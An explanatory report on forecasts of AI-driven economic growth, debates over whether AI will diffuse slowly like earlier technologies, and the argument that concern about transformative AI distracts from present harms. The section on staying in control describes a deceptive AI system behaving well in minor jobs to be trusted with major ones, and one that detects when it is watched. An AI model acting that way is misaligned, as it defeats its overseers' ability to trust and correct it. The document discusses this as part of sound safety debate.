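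The modest scenario uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast, but the gains arrive in 2030 instead of 2034. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7 percent in 1999.

Only the extreme scenario clearly counts as transformative under Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold, which requires productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. Productivity grows 7.3 percent a year in that scenario, 2.3 percent in the substantial scenario, and 1 percent without AI. Even in the extreme scenario, economic output grows at only about half of the 30 percent a year that forecasters call explosive growth.

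In the extreme scenario, total income rises by about a third but labour's share of it falls by about a quarter, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers would fully offset their losses and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They note that governments have never made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

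These results depend heavily on how quickly people can build data centres and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues admit that their main assumption implies more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by arguing that investors around the world can pay for computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build.

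How quickly wages adjust determines who bears the losses. If wages for cognitive work could fall immediately to the level that kept people employed, they would end up 42 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and unemployment would barely rise. If they adjusted very slowly, unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, that share would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years. Nobody can rule this out using current data, because the three scenarios start from nearly the same point and barely separate before the end of 2027. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the paper's reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest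 scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The questions covered when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

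The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI and growth of 5.3 percent a year, which is very close to the substantial scenario.

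The middle half of respondents gave answers implying 3 to 19 percent of extra GDP. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suited it. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation, so the results may not represent the whole public.

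The survey asked respondents for their opinions about AI, not for forecasts of economic growth, and the model used its own assumptions to convert those opinions into growth rates. The result is useful mainly because it shows that beliefs many people already hold about AI imply growth much faster than normal, though well short of 15 percent.

### Why Moll and Imas doubt double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, although they call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They have also bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, which is a safer claim than the one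 in their essay.

They recommend considering what people's incomes will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Income would double in that time with growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. At the usual 2 percent, income would rise by about 35 percent in 15 years, so Moll and Imas's baseline is already a very large change.

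They accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth if machines replace labour. But they think this would require five assumptions to hold at once, and they doubt that all five will. The extreme scenario is a good test of how much each assumption matters.

In the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work and no physical work, so the scenario does not require fast automation across the whole economy. But it does require firms to adopt AI extremely quickly. The share of suitable work that they give to AI would have to rise from about 10 percent to 60 percent by 2030. If adoption took ten years instead, the economy could end up just as large without ever growing by 15 percent a year.

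**Continued high spending on what AI automates.** When something becomes much cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add less to the economy. Spending shifts towards things that AI has not automated, such as scarce physical inputs and services where customers want a human. Korinek and colleagues' model includes a version of this effect. In the extreme scenario, the share of spending on each automated task falls by more than a quarter, yet growth still reaches 15 percent. The shift in spending therefore does not prevent a short burst of rapid growth, but it would make it harder to sustain.

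The scenario is most vulnerable in its assumption that there will be enough buyers and enough investment. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the model leaves out the shortage of buyers that Rungcharoenkitkul warns could follow. In a related criticism, the economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that most economic studies of AI are about how much it will raise productivity, and few are about what people will want the extra output for. The model also leaves out the construction of data centres, which has the opposite effect because it adds to demand now.

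The 15 percent figure excludes losses from AI-driven cyber incidents, because Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks and financial disruption out of all their scenarios. A serious attack on banks or power companies could cancel out a year of gains. That possibility is a good reason to expect slower growth, but it doesn't weaken the case for prioritising safety.

In the extreme scenario, very little growth comes from AI automating research and speeding up technological progress. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. However, Anthropic says that AI would probably need to improve itself recursively to become as capable as the scenario assumes. Automated AI research therefore matters a great deal, mainly because it would make AI better at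 ordinary work.

Moll and Imas are therefore too strict in saying that all five assumptions have to hold. A model can produce a year of double-digit growth with automation limited to office work and almost no acceleration in general research. Their conclusion still looks sound for the next few years, because the scenario requires extremely fast adoption, plentiful capital, willing buyers and no major disaster, all by 2030. It is less certain for the full 15 years, because that would leave time for robots to take over physical work. Korinek and colleagues left out this possibility and gave it as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

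Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies expect too much because they see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy works the same way. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Economists, on the other hand, may expect too little. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected growth far below 30 percent even if AI progressed rapidly. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the researchers thought participants might have relied too much on the historical figures shown on their screens.

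### Why economists and technologists still disagree

Discussion has not brought superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' median was still 25 percent.

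The institute tried again with a smaller group, as Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts. Over two months, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case. They had to summarise its main arguments well enough to satisfy the people who held them. Their forecasts still did not converge, so the disagreement probably does not come from a simple failure to listen.

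The essay's author, a sceptic about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to change anyone's mind. People's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, most of it unrelated to AI. Someone who has studied two centuries of steady growth needs very strong evidence to expect a break from it. To raise their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from 2.5 percent to 25 percent, they would need evidence about 13 times more likely to appear if such growth were coming than if it were not.

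Economic models rarely provide strong evidence, because their results depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, growth either explodes or continues as usual depending on the inputs. Coey notes that their paper also suggests output might be only 4 percent higher by 2040. An economist could reasonably read the paper as support for caution, and a technologist could reasonably read it as proof that an explosion is possible.

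Matt Clancy took the sceptical side in a 2023 debate for the same magazine, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, but acknowledged that some fairly mainstream models imply such growth once AI can do any mental work a person can. According to the Asterisk essay, people were still making the same arguments about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence three years later.

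This explanation is convincing within its limits, though the author admits that calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade anyone is partly circular. The disagreement may also look larger than it is because people are often talking about different periods. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while the tournament covered the whole period up to 2100. Someone could accept their forecast for the next 15 years and also agree with the AI experts about the rest of the century.

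Evidence about the near term should improve soon, because researchers can measure what share of tasks AI can do, how often firms use it and how much it saves. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which scenario is closest to the truth. Such data could settle whether 15 percent growth by 2030 is realistic, but would be much less useful for predicting what happens after machines can do nearly everything.

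### Which claims are overstated?

The charge of overstatement is strongest against confident predictions of extremely fast growth within a stated period, several of which Moll and Imas cite. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret Douglas's remark as growth of 100 percent a year, more than six times the rate in the extreme scenario. Amodei's figure is possible under that scenario's assumptions, but current data give no reason to consider it the most likely outcome.

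Claims about AI's capabilities hold up much better, since Moll and Imas accept them. So do warnings about jobs and inequality, because AI could seriously harm workers without causing explosive growth. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Korinek and colleagues also describe a worse case in which AI mostly replaces people and creates no new tasks for them, while capital expands slowly. GDP is then 7 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gains.

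Central forecasts of growth leave the case for preventing catastrophes largely intact, because they describe what will probably happen if nothing goes badly wrong, while the argument for safety work concerns less likely outcomes. In *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill gives the example of a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper whose central forecast is that AI might raise trend growth in American output per person to 2.1 percent for ten years. The paper also includes a scenario in which humanity goes extinct and GDP falls to zero.

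Even Moll and Imas's baseline could be transformative if it lasted. An increase in growth from 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent would be at least as large, in percentage points, as the one the industrial revolution brought. A decade of growth at that rate would be hard to describe as business as usual, though it would not be enough to show that the trend had changed permanently.

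## Will AI spread slowly, as earlier technologies did?

The extreme scenario in the previous section depends on American firms adopting AI within a few years. Earlier technologies took much longer to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will also spread slowly, transforming the economy over decades, and they argue that people can stay in control of it.

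When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they are grouping it with electricity and the internet, which were both transformative. At a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and said he was not a sceptic (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). That would fit Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with much of the AI safety community about how fast the change will come and whether AI will act independently of the people who use it.

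### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* on research into how earlier inventions spread. A new AI method has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy. The software examples in the table are from slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What slows it down |
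|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Making products reliable, often by learning from real use |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | Learning new skills and habits |
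| Diffusion | Use spreads through society, and organisations, laws and customs adapt | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms and changing rules |

The argument depends least on the invention stage. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other stages would still take time. They also give some reasons to expect limits on invention. They note that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

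For innovation, they compare two AI systems that improved through practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data on the road, but this took over two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars in traffic to learn from their crashes. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra separated two causes of delay: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still has faults. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also never written down, so an AI system may have to learn some jobs separately in each firm.

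Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex model, sold by the software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

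Even in ordinary office work, many people try AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20 percent of adults after three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparison is unfair because computers were expensive and their owners may have used them far more than people use generative AI.

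### Electricity in factories

Their main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing steam with electric power. The large gains came once they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them, all of which they learned to do only by experimenting.

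Electricity also needed power stations, cables and motors, but an AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answered this objection in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day.

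They concede that instant release probably speeds up diffusion slightly, and they think it explains why AI seems to be arriving faster than the internet did. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home, but people today have to decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

The history of electricity is good evidence that a long delay is possible, but weaker evidence about how long the delay will be this time. An office that runs on software has less to rebuild than a factory with a steam engine, and AI can help write the new software. AI can do less about slow regulators or managers who do not want to reorganise their departments.

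### Why high scores may not lead to use

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn very little from this about whether it could practise law. The exam mainly tests knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about the best strategy, so nobody can mark the result automatically. That kind of work is the hardest to test, and automating it would change the profession most.

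Forecasts can also rely on exam performance, which is weak evidence of when AI could replace professional workers. The forecasting site Metaculus asked when machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of this by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer trials in which professionals do realistic work with AI's help. Such trials usually found modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than it replaced them.

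Another reason for slow adoption is that an AI system can be capable of a task but unreliable at it. Suppose two systems both score 70 percent on a set of 100 tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task each time it tries. If both attempt every task ten times, the first gets 70 tasks right every time, and the second only about three (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). A firm could safely give the first system those 70 tasks, but could give the second almost none. Narayanan found that none of the AI agent benchmarks his team examined could distinguish between two such systems.

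Narayanan's team at Princeton University measured AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. It tested whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes in their surroundings, detect their own failures, and avoid irreversible mistakes. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. If this continues, firms will go on using AI mainly as an assistant in high-stakes work. Narayanan hopes reliability will improve, though, and his results do not rule out faster progress.

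### Can people stay in control?

The essay's argument about safety is largely separate from its argument about the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger comes from a system's power to change its surroundings, and that people can limit this power however capable AI becomes. Some of their methods come from older branches of engineering: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think firms will want this control anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

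They also doubt that AI will become far more capable than people. Modern humans are vastly more capable than their distant ancestors, with much the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so people can do more as it improves.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that misunderstands its instructions to be shut down before it can cause a catastrophe. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system is a harder case, because it could behave well in minor jobs to be trusted with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help detect it.

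This part of the argument is much less convincing than the part about diffusion. Good behaviour in small jobs is weak evidence about a system that can tell when it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor later accepted some of this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that Asterisk published in November 2025. They all agreed that AI systems will continue to have goals their developers did not intend, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor still think other forms of control can manage this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

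### Two ways to be wrong

The two views lead to conflicting policies. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence may want governments to license powerful AI, restrict exports of computer chips or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These nonproliferation measures limit how many people and companies have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the measures would do harm if AI is a normal technology, because a few companies would gain more power and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who depended on it. They do not think policymakers can resolve the conflict by compromising.

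Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot predict. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more effort into email filters, secure browsers and staff training than into making models refuse. Against biological weapons, they would rely on controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for them.

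| Error | What governments do | Cost if they are wrong | Can they correct it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for sudden change that does not come | Restrict powerful AI to a few approved companies | Slower medical and economic progress, less competition, shared weaknesses, lost freedoms, and less attention to harms such as inequality and surveillance | Partly. They can repeal the rules, though the approved companies would resist, and nobody can recover the lost years |
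| Failing to prepare for sudden change that does come | Let powerful AI spread without the means to monitor or stop it | Severe attacks, a seizure of power, loss of control over AI or, at worst, human extinction | Possibly not |

Failing to prepare could do much more harm, and some of it would be permanent. If it would do 99 times as much harm as unnecessary restrictions, then restrictions that fully prevented that harm would break even at a 1 percent chance of sudden change. But Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions probably would not work, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost of training them keeps falling. A government that relied on restrictions might then face a catastrophe with few other defences. The difference in harm is therefore a strong reason to prepare, but not a sufficient reason for any particular drastic measure.

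Some measures reduce the risk of one error without much increasing the risk of the other. The joint statement supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and the publication of developers' safety measures. It also opposes letting current AI control critical systems by itself. These steps would help officials notice sudden change, but they would not stop a company from building a dangerous system, so people who expect sudden change soon often want further measures.

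Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some policies that could do harm if their view of AI is wrong. They would cautiously encourage competition and open models, though they admit both could make a superintelligence harder to control. Governments would need to be ready to change course, but they could not recall an open model once people had downloaded it.

### The boldest users

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply and the most detailed one, objects that hospitals and courts are unusually cautious and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In one study, 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to choose an official tool. The reply also describes how, in July 2025, a major social network's AI chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took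 it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think surveys such as the one of doctors combine very different uses of AI. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The difference between 76 and 12 percent is too large to be chance, and probably comes from differences in the questions and in who was asked. Neither figure measures how often doctors followed the advice.

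Evidence that AI is spreading slowly counts much more against forecasts of explosive growth than against fears about safety. Growth and wages depend on what most firms do, so a few enthusiasts cannot change them much, but one reckless company or government might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about safety.

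The AI Futures Project also doubts that self-driving cars show any general limit on how fast AI can learn. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The cars took longer because they learned much less from each hour on the road, and future AI may learn far more efficiently. This is a strong objection to the claim that innovation must take decades. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the later stages must also be slow, because regulators and passengers would still want proof that an AI driver was safe.

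Other critics object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a large share of human occupations, which few people would call normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts much of the essay's account of benchmarks and slow diffusion but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

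Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's social effects are hard to foresee, and give the example of people forming relationships with chatbots. They say their essay "AI as Normal Technology" would ideally have been called "AI as Technology". Their central claim is that AI affects society only through a long chain of human decisions, which gives people many chances to shape the result. They admit that many readers find this almost tautological. Their claim that AI will take decades to spread is easier to test.

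### How much do people use AI at work?

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

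Fewer companies report a financial effect from AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) reports that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed saw any effect on operating profit, a share that has stopped rising. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than the figures on use do, because AI's abilities improved greatly over the same period. But profit is an imperfect measure. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. A firm that has just started using AI also has to pay for software and training before it benefits.

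*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, presented at a historians' meeting in November, says that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That seems right so far for most workplaces. But use of a new technology often grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the first few years of a fast transition can look much like those of a slow one.

### Have people lost their jobs?

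Evidence on employment also points to gradual change, with young workers the most likely exception. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022, firms in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but that total employment shows no clear fall.

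Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics (2026) reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain part of the decline in Canada. The American gap may have other causes too, though its size makes AI a strong candidate. A firm can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring beginners, which may be why the effect appears among young people first.

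Narayanan expects AI to change jobs more often than it eliminates them. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown, partly because faster scans increased demand. Narayanan also says that employment of translators has stayed fairly stable, but the 2025 essay listed them among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses.

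The present figures measure the effects of AI that mostly helps workers, so they don't rule out heavy job losses later. If AI becomes reliable enough to work without supervision, employers will have less reason to keep the people who now check its output.

### Rewriting software in days

Change has come much faster in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took one engineer, supervising Claude, 11 days.

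*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a larger case. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the program behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

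Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. He estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of the work before AI. If so, making that third instant would let the same people produce at most 1.5 times as much, because the other two-thirds would remain. But the engineer estimates that GitHub finished about three to seven times sooner than it would have before AI, and with fewer people.

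The two results are compatible, because a rewrite is an unusual kind of project. Engineers can work out most of what to build from the old program, and they can check the new one by comparing its behaviour with the old. That leaves mostly the kind of work AI does best. These cases show that a large job can speed up very suddenly once its other bottlenecks are gone, but not that AI can build any new product several times faster. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering seemed modest, but that description is now out of date.

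### Predictions that have held and predictions under strain

Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right that much better models would not quickly transform most workplaces, the point their essay emphasises most. They also expected models to reach high benchmark scores without this transformation. According to the joint statement, AI might outscore experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, cites results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

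Their predictions about scientific discovery have done worse. Everyone who signed the joint statement expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical problems that AI has solved since the statement already count against this. In July Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the sudden insights behind great discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow fields. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. He can reply that he expected AI to improve fastest where computers can check the answers, as they can with proofs.

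It is too early to judge some of their other claims. In the essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the joint statement, they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

They also say in the statement that they would consider their view to have failed if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within about ten years. Such systems could do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best humans, and faster and more cheaply. Few people with a general view of technology offer such a clear test.

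### Do AI companies escape the limits?

The most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the speed of AI's effects may depend more on a few workplaces than on how often, for example, accountants use chatbots. The AI Futures Project thinks three groups matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have skilled staff and little regulation, so almost nothing prevents them from using their newest models at once. If those models could take over AI research, AI might improve very quickly, and the resulting systems might then help to remove barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

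Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. But Narayanan expects self-improvement to help most with qualities that computers can measure, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. He also thinks that much of what limits AI lies outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of people, no matter how intelligent its inventor is.

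He and his colleagues have begun to test whether AI can do open-ended research. They give agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have studied but not yet published on, so the agents cannot look up the answer and the judges know the subject well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

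But AI can speed up research without being able to write a good paper alone. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. AI companies seem to avoid most of the delays in adoption and diffusion, because their own engineers are the users and have strong reasons to learn. But the companies still need computing power and people who can judge which ideas are worth testing.

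If AI improved rapidly inside a few companies, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs and growth would mostly still hold, but their argument about safety would be much weaker. They left military AI out of their essay because its capabilities are secret and its dynamics are unusual.

They also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This is true only if deployment includes a company's use of its own unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely observe. In the Asterisk statement, they and their critics agreed that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that companies should quickly tell the public what their newest systems can do.

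## Does concern about transformative AI draw attention and money away from present harms?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that one downside of preparing for a sudden change that never comes would be less attention to inequality and surveillance. Many critics of the AI safety community argue that talk of a future catastrophe already takes attention, money and political effort away from present harms, a claim researchers call the distraction hypothesis. Whether it is true is an empirical question, though people on both sides often treat the answer as obvious. The answer could differ between, say, public attention and grants.

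In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Madison Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse but fears that if all the panic about AI focuses on that, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in 2023 that putting hypothetical catastrophes ahead of existing harms also diverts money and legislators' attention. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat.

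In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru accused AI companies of marketing faulty, unreliable products as superintelligent, and of lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* combined several of these complaints. According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race one another, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

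### Does the charge apply to transformative AI?

Nearly all these critics are talking about extinction, which is only one possible result of transformative AI. Mollick thinks people neglect jobs, schools and health care. Any transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution would greatly change all three, and economists who study transformative AI already work on jobs. His complaint is that people concentrate on one possible outcome and ignore the others, and more interest in transformative AI in the broad sense would help with that.

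Gebru's charge carries over much better, because a company can benefit from the belief that its products are immensely powerful even if that belief doesn't frighten anyone. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) includes Trump's remarks at the White House ceremony, where he said that some people consider AI bigger than the industrial revolution. Karnofsky makes the same comparison, but Trump used it to praise the industry.

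The charge of distraction also applies to funders who use the transformative AI framing to rank causes, as Karnofsky did when he put misuse and accidents ahead of job loss. But "distraction" is an odd word for a deliberate decision to move money toward the problem a funder ranks higher. Critics need to show that the ranking is wrong.

Of AI's present harms, biased decisions are probably the most likely to be neglected because of a focus on transformative AI. Job losses will get more attention if AI becomes more powerful, because they are likely to grow with it. But a biased system for screening tenants can do a lot of damage without being powerful, so someone looking for effects on the scale of the industrial revolution will tend to overlook it.

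### Four alleged effects

Critics have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into a formal argument, without attributing the result to any one critic. It has two premises:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians who concentrate on future AI.
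2. If the talk has those effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The table gives their answers.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
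| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | They found no evidence that it does, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could support work on both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate debates and call for self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not. Executives already had power and money | It could |
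| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of it | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

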